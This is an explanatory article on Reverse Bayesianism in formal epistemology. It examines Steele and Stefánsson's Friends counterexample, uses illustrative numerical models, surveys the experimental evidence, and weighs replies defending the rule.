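# Steele and Stefánsson's Friends example against Reverse Bayesianism

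## What Reverse Bayesianism says and why it was accepted

Reverse Bayesianism is a rule in formal epistemology and decision theory for revising beliefs when a person thinks of a possibility they had never considered. It requires them to keep the ratios among their old degrees of belief. Someone who thought rain twice as likely as snow should still think so after it occurs to them that tomorrow might bring fog.

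Economists and philosophers proposed versions of Reverse Bayesianism in the 2010s to extend the standard Bayesian theory of learning to a case it leaves out. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (*Mind*, 2021) that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. One of their counterexamples is the Friends example, in which a person who suspects an affair hears that a surprise party would also explain what they saw.

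### Credence and conditionalization

Bayesians represent a person's degrees of belief, called credences, as numbers from 0 to 1, and write P(A) for the person's credence in the proposition A. Credences must obey the laws of probability. In particular, the credences in a set of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1 if the set covers everything the person considers possible.

Steele and Stefánsson's running illustration is a cinema that shows one international movie each evening. A filmgoer cannot find out in advance which movie it will be. They know only that it will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. Suppose their credences are these:

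| | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| German | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Now the filmgoer learns that the movie is French. The standard rule for updating credences after learning that E is true is conditionalization. The new credence in any claim B is the old credence in B given E, which is P(B & E) divided by P(E). The old credence in "French" was 0.4, so the new credence in a thriller is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the new credence in a comedy is 0.75. Both German entries drop to zero. Both French entries grow by a factor of 2.5, so a French comedy remains three times as likely as a French thriller. Conditionalization is conservative in the sense that it preserves the proportions among the possibilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

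But suppose nobody tells the filmgoer anything about tonight's movie, and it just occurs to them that the movie could be a drama. The four old entries already add up to 1, so no probability is left for drama. The filmgoer also has no old credence in "drama", or in anything else given "drama", to put into the formula.

Retroactively giving drama a probability of zero does not help. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) point out in *New theory about old evidence* that the standard framework in effect assigns zero to every hypothesis outside the current set, and that a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there under conditionalization whatever the evidence. P(drama & E) can never exceed P(drama), so the fraction P(drama & E)/P(E) is always zero. Philosophers of science call this the problem of new theories, since scientists do come to believe theories that nobody had thought of a generation earlier.

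### Expansion and refinement

Awareness growth means considering a possibility for the first time, rather than learning that it is true. Steele and Stefánsson use the cinema example to distinguish two forms of it.

When the filmgoer realizes that the movie could be a drama, the table gains a column with two new possibilities, French drama and German drama. Both are incompatible with all four old possibilities. This is a case of expansion, because the filmgoer had wrongly taken "thriller or comedy" to cover every case.

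The filmgoer might instead realize that, because their French and German are shaky, it matters whether the dialogue is easy or difficult. This is a refinement, which splits each old entry in two without adding a column, so "French thriller" becomes "French thriller with easy dialogue" and "French thriller with difficult dialogue". A refinement need not split every entry (perhaps only French dialogue varies in difficulty). In real life the two forms of awareness growth can occur together, but the pure cases are enough to test a rule.

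### The rule

Write P for a person's credences before awareness growth and P+ for their credences afterwards. A basic proposition is a simple claim without "not", "and" or "or", such as "the movie is French". Reverse Bayesianism, in Steele and Stefánsson's formulation, is the requirement that for any two basic propositions A and B which the person already entertained, regarded as incompatible and gave positive credence,

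P(A)/P(B) = P+(A)/P+(B).

Take a filmgoer who considers three genres and has credence 0.6 in a thriller, 0.3 in a comedy and 0.1 in a western. Drama occurs to them, and they give it 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old genres to share in their old proportions, so each old credence shrinks to four fifths of its size:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Comedy | 0.3 | 0.24 |
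| Western | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Drama | not considered | 0.2 |

A thriller is still twice as likely as a comedy and six times as likely as a western. If the filmgoer later learns that the movie is not a drama, conditionalization divides each old genre's credence by 0.8, which restores the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The name comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) in *Reverse Bayesianism*. It fits because adding a possibility and scaling down the credences in the others reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest.

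Reverse Bayesianism does not determine the filmgoer's credence of 0.2 in drama. If the filmgoer had given drama 0.9, the old genres would have fallen to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and their ratios would still have been the same. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this but deny that it is a special weakness. They reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not specify starting credences either, and that both theories constrain how people move from old credences to new ones.

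The rule is stricter for refinement. "French" and "German" still cover all the cases after the filmgoer starts thinking about difficulty, so their credences must still add up to 1. Because the rule also keeps their ratio fixed, neither credence can change. In the first table, French stays at 0.4 and German at 0.6, and the filmgoer can choose only how to divide each credence between easy and difficult dialogue.

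The rule covers only basic propositions because the ratio between a proposition and its negation may need to change. Before drama came up, "thriller" had credence 0.6 and "not a thriller" had 0.4. The credences of a proposition and its negation always add up to 1, so holding their ratio fixed would keep "thriller" at 0.6. The same reasoning would keep comedy at 0.3 and western at 0.1, leaving nothing for drama. "Not a thriller" used to amount to "comedy or western" and now also includes drama, so its credence ought to be able to rise (in the example it goes from 0.4 to 0.52).

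A drawback of the restriction is that which propositions are basic depends on vocabulary. A speaker with a single word for "French or German" could count as basic a proposition that an English speaker builds with "or". Steele and Stefánsson accept this dependence because, in their model, a person's basic propositions define that person's state of awareness.

### Karni and Vierø's argument from choice

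Karni and Vierø derive the ratio rule from assumptions about how people choose. In the working paper behind the article (Karni and Vierø 2010, also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*), they build the space of possibilities from the acts open to a person and the consequences those acts might have. A state, in their sense, assigns one consequence to every act. With two medical treatments and two consequences, cure and no cure, there are four states: both treatments work, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does.

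Awareness can then grow by expansion, when a new consequence is discovered, or by refinement, when a new act is discovered. If the patient discovers a third consequence, say partial recovery, the four old states remain and five are added, making nine. If the patient instead discovers a third treatment, each of the four old states splits in two, according to whether the new treatment works, making eight. Karni and Vierø's example of a new consequence is Columbus's discovery of a new continent, which he could not have listed among the possible outcomes of his voyage. Their example of a new act is the invention of option trading, which was a new way of reaching familiar gains and losses.

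Karni and Vierø assume that the person maximizes expected utility at each stage, and then add axioms that connect one stage to the next. One of these, invariant risk preferences, requires the person's ranking of lotteries with known probabilities to stay the same as awareness grows. The main axiom for expansion is awareness consistency. It requires that if two acts have the same consequences as each other in every newly discovered state, the person ranks them as they ranked the corresponding acts before the discovery.

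Two bets show how the ratios follow from this. Suppose the filmgoer, with credences of 0.6 in a thriller and 0.3 in a comedy, values money in proportion to its amount. They are then indifferent between a bet that pays $10 if the movie is a thriller and one that pays $20 if it is a comedy, since each is worth $6 on average. The filmgoer then becomes aware that the movie might be a drama, in which case both bets pay nothing. Awareness consistency requires them to remain indifferent, which they can do only if they still consider a thriller twice as likely as a comedy. At credences of 0.48 and 0.24, for instance, both bets are worth $4.80. A parallel axiom for new acts, projection consistency, links bets on an old state to bets on the group of finer states that replaces it.

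Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, also prove this result without assuming expected utility theory. Their proof covers people who have definite probabilities but may combine them with payoffs in some other way.

The theorem shows that, given the background axioms, a person satisfies awareness consistency exactly when they keep the old ratios, so anyone who doubts the rule has the same grounds for doubting the axiom. But the derivation does make the rule's commitment easier to assess. It seems odd to switch from one bet to another because of a possibility in which both pay the same. The switch would make sense if the new possibility had also changed the filmgoer's view of thrillers and comedies, but the axiom rules out such a change.

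The theorem also covers less than the general rule, because it concerns only the old states and groups of old states. Suppose the filmgoer in the first table adds drama with a total credence of 0.2 and shrinks the four old entries to four fifths of their values. This meets Karni and Vierø's condition however the filmgoer splits the 0.2 between French drama and German drama. If they associate dramas with French cinema and split it 0.15 to 0.05, "French" rises from 0.4 to 0.47 and "German" falls from 0.6 to 0.53. The general rule forbids this, because "French" and "German" are old, basic and incompatible, so it requires a split of 0.08 to 0.12. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that their formulation extends the original proposal beyond the decision model in which Karni and Vierø stated it.

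### The argument from conservative change

The philosophers who adopted the rule argued for it more directly. If conditionalization is right because it changes credences no more than the evidence requires, then becoming aware of a new possibility should also change them no more than necessary.

Wenmackers and Romeijn apply this idea to statistical hypotheses. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*, assuming that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests come back positive. The probability of that result is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about three in ten thousand if it is careless. With equal starting credences, the inspector should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. The inspector then thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips were contaminated, which would have guaranteed five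 positives.

If the inspector gives the new hypothesis, that the strips are contaminated, the same starting credence as the others, it ends up 3,125 times as probable as the hypothesis that the kitchen is careless. The inspector is then no longer nearly certain that the kitchen is careless. But carelessness is still about 3.2 million times as probable as care, as it was before the inspector thought of contamination. That seems right, since contaminated strips would be no reason to change how probable one kind of kitchen is relative to the other.

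Wenmackers and Romeijn support the preserved ratio by analogy with conditionalization, saying that where the old and new sets of possibilities overlap, "the new probability distribution must respect the old distribution". The inspector therefore multiplies every old credence by 1 minus the credence given to the new hypothesis, as the filmgoer did with drama. The framework covers only mutually exclusive hypotheses, and each new one is taken from a catch-all, a proposition such as "something I have not thought of". The analogy with conditionalization has limits. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) contains a proof that the proposal loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and a modified version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

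Richard Bradley's book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) has the widest scope of the three, because it is about people who lack full awareness in general. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates Bradley's position with a weather example. Someone has credence 0.2 that tomorrow will be cold and cloudy, and then realizes that the day might also be humid or not. Bradley holds that learning one's categories were too coarse is no reason to change one's credences in them, so the credence in cold and cloudy stays at 0.2 and is divided between the humid and non-humid cases. If the person realizes instead that it might be misty, where mist excludes the other kinds of weather, the old credences may all fall, but their ratios must stay the same. Mahtani notes that Bradley does not limit the rule to basic propositions.

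Bradley's reasoning, like Wenmackers and Romeijn's, comes down to the condition that a person's credences, conditional on one of the old possibilities holding, should be the same as before. Steele and Stefánsson later call a version of this condition Awareness Rigidity. They grant that the rule may be defensible inside the models its advocates use. In Karni and Vierø's model, new consequences generate states that exclude the old ones by construction, and Wenmackers and Romeijn assume rival theories. Bradley's argument for expansion concerns possibilities inconsistent with the earlier ones, and Steele and Stefánsson think his argument for refinement tacitly assumes uncomplicated cases.

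Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, restates the argument with a horse race. A bettor has studied the two known entrants, Speedy and Steady, and formed a view of their chances. At the last minute a third horse enters, about which the bettor knows nothing. Bradley holds that the bettor's new credences should make room for the third horse and be consistent, and that the bettor should not revise anything without a reason. Few people would dispute this, but the ratio rule follows only with a further premise, that merely learning of a new possibility "does not change the balance of reasons" for and against the old ones.

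The premise is plausible for the race, because the bettor learns nothing about whether Speedy is faster than Steady from the arrival of an unknown horse. Bradley allows that the ratio may change if the two horses run differently in a larger field, but he would then describe the bettor as having gained new information as well as new awareness.

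## The Friends example and why the ratio changes

In Bradley's horse race, the late entrant gives the bettor no reason to rethink the contest between Speedy and Steady. Steele and Stefánsson look for cases where a new possibility does give such a reason. They take two propositions that a person already entertains and find a new possibility that the person regards as evidence for one over the other. They argue that noticing this possibility will make one proposition more probable relative to the other, as learning relevant evidence ordinarily does.

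### The sighting and the party

Someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late. The observer considers whether the two are having an affair, are warm friends, or are only acquaintances, and becomes convinced that it is an affair. The observer then confides in another friend, who suggests something the observer had not thought of, that the two may have been meeting to plan a surprise party for the observer's birthday. The observer now has less confidence that the two are having an affair relative to, for instance, their being warm friends.

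The reaction seems reasonable, but Reverse Bayesianism forbids it, because "affair" and "warm friends" are old, basic and incompatible propositions.

Steele and Stefánsson call this case Example 2 in the *Mind* paper and give it no other name. They repeat it under the same number in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a short book from the same year, and add that the observer has presumably heard of surprise parties but failed to think of one at that moment. They count this as unawareness because they are interested in decisions, and knowing about surprise parties in general doesn't help someone who is about to confront their partner and hasn't thought of one. On their definition, a person is aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further.

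### A numerical model

Steele and Stefánsson give no numbers for the story. The figures below are illustrative, but they help show where the change comes from. "Such a visit" means a visit to the best friend's house while pretending to work late.

| | Credence before the sighting | Chance of such a visit | Credence after the sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 5% | 50% | 94.5% |
| Warm friends | 70% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
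| Acquaintances | 25% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The last column comes from conditionalization. Multiplying the first two columns gives 2.5% for an affair, 0.14% for warm friends and 0.005% for acquaintances, which add up to 2.645%. Dividing each product by that total gives the new credences. The observer initially thought an affair far less likely than a warm friendship. But warm friends almost never behave like this, so an affair is now about 17.9 times as probable as a warm friendship.

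Then comes the remark about the party. Suppose the observer judges that party planning adds 4 percentage points to the chance of such a visit if the two are warm friends, 0.3 points if they are acquaintances, and nothing if they are having an affair. Running the same calculation with the corrected chances gives this:

| | Chance of such a visit | Credence after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Affair | 50% | 45.3% |
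| Warm friends | 4.2% | 53.3% |
| Acquaintances | 0.32% | 1.4% |

The ratio of affair to warm friends has fallen from about 17.9 to 0.85 because the sighting is now weaker evidence for an affair over warm friendship. It used to favor an affair by a factor of 250 (50% against 0.2%), and now favors it by a factor of about 12. The observer's opinion of how common affairs are has not changed, since both calculations use the same 5% and 70%. In the model, hearing the friend mention surprise parties a week before the sighting would not have changed the observer's credences in the three relationships.

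Under Reverse Bayesianism, the credence in an affair has to stay at 94.5%, because the three relationships still cover every case, as French and German did earlier. The observer could consider the party explanation, but could give it a credence of at most 5.5%, rather than the 52% calculated above, because in this model it has to fit inside "warm friends" and "acquaintances".

The size of the drop depends on the chosen figures, but its direction depends on them less. If party planning added only half a percentage point to the chance of the visit for warm friends, the ratio would fall to 5.1, and the observer would still think an affair the likelier of the two. People having an affair can plan parties too, but adding the same 4 points to their chance of such a visit only raises it from 50% to 54%, and the ratio still falls to 0.92. To preserve the old ratio, party planning would have to multiply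 the chance of the visit by 21 under both hypotheses. That is impossible because an affair already gave the visit a 50% chance, which can at most double.

### Relativity and the cinema owner

Example 1 comes from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists had never entertained the special theory of relativity, but we can suppose they had considered whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the person measuring it is moving. The theory bears directly on that question, and it changed their relative confidence in the two answers. Example 1 involves a wholly new idea, while the Friends example involves only a lapse of attention. Steele and Stefánsson think the history of science is full of cases like Example 1. It is less clean than the Friends example, though, because they attribute the change to awareness of the theory and its "subsequent acceptance", and physicists had evidence and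 arguments for accepting it. The observer in the Friends example never has to accept that there is a party.

Refinement can break the rule too. In Example 3, the filmgoer from earlier notices that the dialogue might be easy or difficult. They think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so they expect easy dialogue, which they associate with thrillers. They therefore become more confident of a thriller relative to a comedy. In the first cinema table, each genre had a total credence of 0.5. If the filmgoer is 80% sure of easy dialogue, and thinks that a film with easy dialogue has a 60% chance of being a thriller and one with difficult dialogue a 30% chance, their credence in a thriller rises to 0.54. Without this example, one could give up the rule for expansion but keep it for refinement, where no new possibility takes probability from the old ones.

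### Is the party an expansion or a refinement?

Steele and Stefánsson classify the party case as expansion. Their formal test represents each possibility as a list of the basic propositions true in it. Awareness growth that adds possibilities is a refinement if it also makes some lists longer, and an expansion if it doesn't. Applying the test requires knowing what was on the observer's lists before the remark, and the story doesn't determine that.

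Perhaps the observer had been thinking about reasons for the visit as well as relationships. An old possibility would then be "warm friends, social call", and the remark adds "warm friends, planning a party", which is no more detailed than the old one, so this is an expansion. The party is a new column in the table, like drama in the cinema example, and the relationships are the rows, like French and German.

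Perhaps the observer instead had only the three relationships in mind. The remark then divides "warm friends" into those who are planning a party and those who are not, and does the same to "acquaintances". This is a refinement, because some of the original possibilities have each been split into two.

The same numbers fit both descriptions:

| | No party planning | Planning a party |
|---|---|---|
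| Affair | 45.3% | 0% |
| Warm friends | 2.5% | 50.7% |
| Acquaintances | 0.1% | 1.4% |

If this is an expansion, the left-hand column holds all the old possibilities and the right-hand column is new. If it is a refinement, each row is an old possibility, and two of the three have split.

The general rule fails on either reading, since it compares the whole "affair" row with the whole "warm friends" row. But the choice of reading matters for Karni and Vierø's original result, which keeps fixed only the ratios among old states. On the expansion reading, the old states are the entries in the left-hand column, and their ratio is unchanged, since 45.3 to 2.5 is the same as 94.5 to 5.3, allowing for rounding. The observer satisfies Karni and Vierø's condition but violates the general rule. On the refinement reading, the old states are the rows, and the observer violates both.

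So Steele and Stefánsson's preferred classification weakens their example against the economists' version of the rule. That classification is probably still the better reading. The friend offers the party as another explanation of the partner's behavior, and someone who has just concluded there is an affair has presumably been asking why the partner was at the house.

### Experiments with a neutral possibility

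Researchers have run several experiments on how people respond when they learn of a new possibility. Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues (2020) report two of them, both using urns, in a working paper also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*.

The first experiment had 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. They watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, but they weren't told these numbers. They then estimated the probability of each prize, with payments designed to reward honest answers. Next the experimenters brought out a second urn, showed that it contained a new prize, and emptied it into the first. There were always 15 new balls, each worth 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others. Participants then estimated all the probabilities again. The experimenters had told two of the four groups beforehand that new balls might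 be added. They had told the other two that the urn held exactly two prizes, which was true at the time.

The added balls don't change the ratio of 80s to 190s. Their true probabilities fall from 40% and 60% to 32% and 48%. Participants came fairly close to preserving this ratio. Their average estimates fell by 8 to 10 percentage points for the smaller of the old prizes and by 11 to 14 for the larger, and in three of the four groups the change in the ratio was not statistically significant. In the fourth group, which had a warning and saw the high prize, 61 of 100 people moved their ratio in the same direction, but the average shift was close to zero.

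Only 68 of the 343 participants in the analysis kept their ratio exactly constant, so it would be too strong to say that people follow the rule. The rest raised or lowered their ratio, mostly by small amounts that roughly canceled out.

In the second experiment, 174 participants at the University of Warwick drew marbles from four virtual urns, 30 draws from each, without knowing which colors were inside. After every draw they estimated how many of the 100 marbles were of each color seen so far and how many were of colors not yet seen. Becker and colleagues compared the ratios among the old colors just before and just after a new one appeared. They found no significant change in any of their nine tests after correcting for multiple testing. Inertia may partly explain this result. When a third color appeared in the second urn, 75 of 169 people kept the ratio constant, but 46 of those had not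 changed their estimates at all, and the software provided a button for re-entering the previous answer.

The same participants broke a more basic rule. When a new color appears, the estimate for that color plus the estimate for colors still unseen should equal the previous estimate for unseen colors. The participants' sums were consistently too high, by an average of 23% to 132% depending on the urn and how many colors had already appeared. They therefore kept their ratios steady without being good at Bayesian reasoning in general.

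The new possibility in these experiments was designed to be neutral, since a red marble is no reason to think black more common relative to white. In *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, the registration of a follow-up experiment, Becker and colleagues (2024) state that Reverse Bayesianism depends on the assumption that new events provide no information about past ones. They also concede that behavior in line with the rule is then hard to distinguish from no reaction. To address this, they let the composition of the urns change. In the published article on the project, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues report that people preserve the ratios when the new world contains elements of the old one, but eventually overhaul their earlier beliefs if a change of regime is possible.

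### Experiments with a competing cause

The urns have no counterpart to the party, which is a new explanation for something the person has already seen. Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn (2024), in *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology*, come much closer. In one of their four scenarios, participants read that rain overnight was unlikely and that the lawn was wet in the morning, then judged how likely it was that it had rained. Some of them then learned that a neighbor had a sprinkler that on rare occasions came on by accident at night and, when it did, often left the lawn wet. They judged the probability of rain again before hearing whether the sprinkler had come on this time. The other scenarios had the same structure. In one, a car started slowly, and the cause could be a weak battery or a faulty starter motor.

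Fuchs and colleagues classify the sprinkler as a refinement because it adds a new variable to the story. If "rain" and "dry night" are the two old basic propositions, Reverse Bayesianism then requires no change. But participants lowered their estimates of rain. The drop was not statistically significant in the first experiment (237 people, p = 0.16) but was in the second (288 people, p = 0.003). Only about a third of each sample answered the extra question. Participants also read how often the sprinkler came on and how often it wet the lawn, so they learned more than that a sprinkler was possible.

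The study mainly tested a different proposal, the Maximum Entropy approach, under which people should adopt the most even probabilities their information allows and, when they notice a new possibility, recompute everything as if they had known about it from the start. Fuchs and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who knew about both causes from the beginning and those who learned of them one at a time, which fits the proposal. This result needs some caution for the second experiment, because the main statistics are almost identical to those of the first and include a figure that matches the first sample's size, so there may be a copying error. The evidence for the drop in the second experiment comes from a separate test.

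The drop does not fit the Maximum Entropy calculation, for a reason that bears on the Friends example. In the worked version, rain has a probability of 15%, and the lawn is wet on 99% of rainy nights and 5% of dry ones. A wet lawn raises the probability of rain to about 78%. Becoming aware of the sprinkler leaves it at 78%, and only learning that the sprinkler ran lowers it, to about 19%. Awareness alone has no effect because the calculation holds the 5% fixed. That figure covers wet lawns on dry nights from any cause, including the sprinkler.

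The observer in the Friends example could in principle reason the same way. Suppose the observer meant the 0.2% to cover every reason warm friends might have for such a visit, including reasons the observer couldn't think of. If the observer stood by that figure, the party would account for only part of it, and the ratio would remain at 17.9. The example depends on the observer having set the figure low because no innocent reason came to mind. Once one does, keeping the old figure would be odd.

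### What the data can show about a norm

Reverse Bayesianism is a claim about how people ought to revise their credences, so evidence of how they do revise them cannot settle whether it is correct. Becker and colleagues describe the rule as compelling both normatively and descriptively, but their data support only the descriptive claim. In their first experiment, the ratio should stay constant because nobody removed or added any of the old balls. Steele and Stefánsson would give the same answer, because the new prize favors neither of the old ones. The urn results therefore cannot support the general rule over a weaker one that applies only when the new possibility is neutral between the old ones.

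The sprinkler results are more useful because the two views disagree about that case. They suggest that ordinary reasoners react to a newly noticed cause much as the observer reacts to the party, which makes it harder to dismiss the example as an intuition that only a few philosophers share. But we shouldn't rely too heavily on these results to decide how people should reason. In the marble experiment, most people's estimates of the unseen colors were wrong in the same direction, and nobody would revise the probability laws to fit those estimates.

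## Replies in defense of Reverse Bayesianism

### The intended scope of the rule

The mildest reply to the Friends example is that nobody designed Reverse Bayesianism for such a case. Its advocates' models concern new possibilities that exclude the old ones, but a surprise party is compatible with warm friendship, since warm friends are the people most likely to plan one. Steele and Stefánsson grant that the rule may hold within those models. They dispute only the general rule, which they think Bradley, at least, had in mind.

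A defender could try to reconcile the example with Reverse Bayesianism by treating "affair", "warm friends with no party" and "planning a party" as rival hypotheses. The first two then keep the old ratio of 17.9, as on the expansion reading. But the observer wants to know whether the pair are having an affair or are just close, and friends who plan a party together are close. A rule that covers only friends who are not planning a party doesn't answer that question.

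Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the economists' result to cases where discovering a new consequence rules out some states that the person used to think possible. This doesn't cover the Friends example either, because the observer still thinks all three relationships are possible after the remark.

### Whether the propositions stay the same

Steele and Stefánsson consider a defender who replies that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition after the remark than before it, so there is no single ratio to compare. This reply is most plausible if a proposition is just the set of possibilities in which it is true. In the numerical model, the proposition that changes is "warm friends", which comes to include the possibility of party planning. The old proposition is now expressed by "warm friends with no party", and its ratio to "affair" is still 17.9.

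Steele and Stefánsson accept part of this reply. In their own model, too, a proposition can cover different possibilities once a person's awareness grows. But they treat it as the same proposition, which the person now understands differently. They call it ad hoc to treat it as a different proposition, and they think doing so removes most of the rule's appeal.

Suppose that before the remark the observer had bet $10, at long odds, that the two were only warm friends. It then turns out that they are warm friends and were planning a party. The observer has won, and the other side could not refuse to pay on the grounds that the bet concerned warm friends of some other kind. People keep their bets, plans and suspicions when they think of something new, so a rule for revising beliefs is of little use to them if it treats the old beliefs as having disappeared.

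A defender might add that if a new possibility bears on the old propositions, the case isn't genuine awareness growth. That would make Reverse Bayesianism true by definition. Steele and Stefánsson reply that their examples are as genuine as any other cases of awareness growth.

Roussos (2024) treats the question of identity more systematically in *Awareness revision and belief extension*. Roussos separates awareness revision, in which a person works out which new propositions correspond to which old ones, from belief extension, in which they assign credences. A reformulated Reverse Bayesianism then applies only to propositions that the person has already matched. Roussos designed this to handle a family of counterexamples from Mahtani, and proposes that people should match conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of their possibilities that the new awareness doesn't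 disturb.

In the Friends example, conservative matching seems to work against the rule. The remark gives the observer no reason to doubt that the three relationships exclude one another and cover every case, so the observer should match the new "warm friends" with the old one. The rule then requires a ratio of 17.9, and the counterexample still holds. Matching the old "warm friends" with "warm friends with no party" would avoid this, but only by relying again on the claim about meaning. Roussos presents the proposal as partial, and it is mainly useful when the matching is in doubt, which it isn't here.

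### Correcting an oversight

The observer knew about surprise parties all along, so a defender can say that the observer reasoned carelessly after the sighting and that the remark corrected the mistake. Reverse Bayesianism is a norm for how rational people respond to new awareness, and it need not preserve the results of careless reasoning.

Steele and Stefánsson answer this objection, which a referee raised, in the case of the filmgoer who thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded. They agree that the filmgoer already knew most of what was needed to reach that conclusion. But the filmgoer had not noticed that dialogue can be easy or difficult, and could not draw the conclusion without noticing this. Similarly, the observer knew about birthdays and surprise parties but had not connected them with the visit.

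In their book, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish lacking an idea from failing to think of a familiar one. Early industrialists could not have considered a global greenhouse effect because it was beyond the science they knew. Someone choosing a career, by contrast, may reason impeccably about pay, hours and prestige but overlook health. Steele and Stefánsson count both as limited awareness and think the line between the two is far from sharp. They also allow that theorists with other purposes may be stricter about what counts as limited awareness rather than a mere mistake, so a defender who takes the stricter view is not misusing the term.

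But the example works without the oversight. Suppose the observer has never heard of surprise parties, because nobody throws them where the observer comes from, and thinks up the idea unaided on the walk home. The observer then has no lapse to correct, and nobody has supplied a new fact. If the observer judges the effect of party planning as before, the ratio still falls from 17.9 to 0.85. Such gaps in awareness are common enough. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, a master's thesis on awareness growth, describes living in the United Kingdom for almost a decade before realizing that parents there can choose their children's middle names. Where Romanovskiy grew up, the father's first name determines the middle name.

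### Awareness first, evidence second

According to another reply, the remark affects the observer in two steps. First, the observer's awareness grows, which leaves every ratio intact. Then the observer learns something, which may change the ratios. Reverse Bayesianism applies only to the first step.

The economist Piermont (2021) offers a precise model of this kind in *Unforeseen Evidence*. A patient gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. The doctor then calls to say that C has two variants and that the patient's tests rule out the second. The patient can't conditionalize on this, because they have no credence in either variant. In Piermont's model, the patient first divides C's 1/4 between the variants, say 1/8 each, without changing the probabilities of A and B. The patient then conditionalizes on the news, which leaves A at 4/7, B at 2/7 and C at 1/7. A is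 still twice as likely as B, but it is now four times as likely as C, rather than twice. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which conditionalizing on the news changes nothing.

In this model, evidence can lower an old proposition's probability relative to another's only by ruling out part of the old one. For the observer's ratio to fall from 17.9 to 0.85, the evidence would have to eliminate at least 95% of the probability of an affair. The friend's remark eliminates none of it, since it only suggests what might have happened. Steele and Stefánsson similarly object that the two-step reply in general is unmotivated, because the learning step would be an odd, spontaneous event that is hard to justify. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), which presents a formal model of awareness growth, also allows awareness to change beliefs without such an event. In its example, a mathematician who becomes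 aware of the Riemann hypothesis and learns nothing else may still change their methods of proof and their beliefs about what is true.

Piermont's model also constrains credences very little when a person learns something along a wholly new dimension, meaning that no old possibility settles whether it is true. It requires only that anything with zero credence stays at zero. Piermont finds this appealing and compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts. It is less appealing for someone defending a ratio rule, because if party planning is a new dimension, the model allows any change in the observer's ratio and so doesn't support a particular one.

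The sighting itself is a better candidate for the learning step. Suppose the observer goes back to the credences held before the sighting, when the ratio of affair to warm friends was 1 to 14. The observer adds the possibility of the party, keeps the ratio at 1 to 14, and then updates on the sighting again with the corrected chances. The result is the same as in the numerical model. This largely answers the charge that the learning step has no basis, because the observer did see the partner go in.

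It also connects the example with the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once a person is certain of some evidence, conditionalizing on it again has no effect, so it is hard to see how that evidence could support a theory they think of later. Wenmackers and Romeijn's food inspector avoids this problem by setting a starting credence for contamination as if the five positive tests had not yet happened.

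But the observer's case differs from the inspector's. A careless kitchen infects 20% of its dishes whether or not anyone has thought of contaminated strips. The chance of the visit if the two are warm friends, however, rises from 0.2% to 4.2%. Some ratios therefore change during the awareness step, before the observer applies the sighting again:

| Credence from before the sighting | Without the party | With the party |
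|---|---|---|
| Affair, and such a visit | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Affair, no such visit | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Warm friends, and such a visit | 0.14% | 2.94% |
| Warm friends, no such visit | 69.86% | 67.06% |

"Warm friends" keeps its total of 70%, but the part that includes a visit becomes 21 times as large. The ratio between the two rows with a visit falls from 17.9 to 0.85 before the sighting is applied, and applying it only removes the other rows. Bradley's version of the rule, which also covers conjunctions, therefore fails before the sighting is applied. The version for basic propositions holds because it ignores conjunctions, and it holds only for the credences from before the sighting. The observer's actual credences when the friend spoke were 94.5% and 5.3%, and their ratio is not preserved.

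Romanovskiy argues that Reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but can still be part of a general procedure for revising credences. That describes its role in the two-step reply fairly well. The rule preserves the ratio of 1 to 14, and the observer changes their mind because of a separate judgment that party planning would make such a visit much more likely. The reply therefore gives the rule a use, but not the one stated in its general formulation.

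### A catch-all from the start

Perhaps the observer should have allowed for the party in advance with a catch-all such as "some innocent reason I have not thought of". In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that orthodox Bayesians are committed to catch-alls whether or not anyone's awareness later grows. On the orthodox view, the whole space of possibilities represents what is necessarily true, which doesn't change when someone has a new idea. So someone who thinks a wrapped book might be a novel or a poetry collection must also have a credence that it is neither. When they think of short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else". All awareness growth is then refinement, including the cases Steele and Stefánsson call expansion.

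Steele and Stefánsson object that some catch-all models limit in advance what a person can come to think of, while others use catch-alls so abstract that it is unclear whether anyone could entertain them. To grasp "everything I have not thought of", a person would seem to need access to a complete set of possibilities, including those they cannot articulate. Steele and Stefánsson admit that this worry may prove too much, since people have credences in many propositions they can't spell out. Their firmer objection is that rationality does not obviously require everyone to have a catch-all, so a model should not build one in. Romanovskiy likewise finds that existing arguments for always including a catch-all fail. *Dynamic Awareness* uses a related device, "shadow propositions", which stand for a person's vague conception of whatever they are unaware of.

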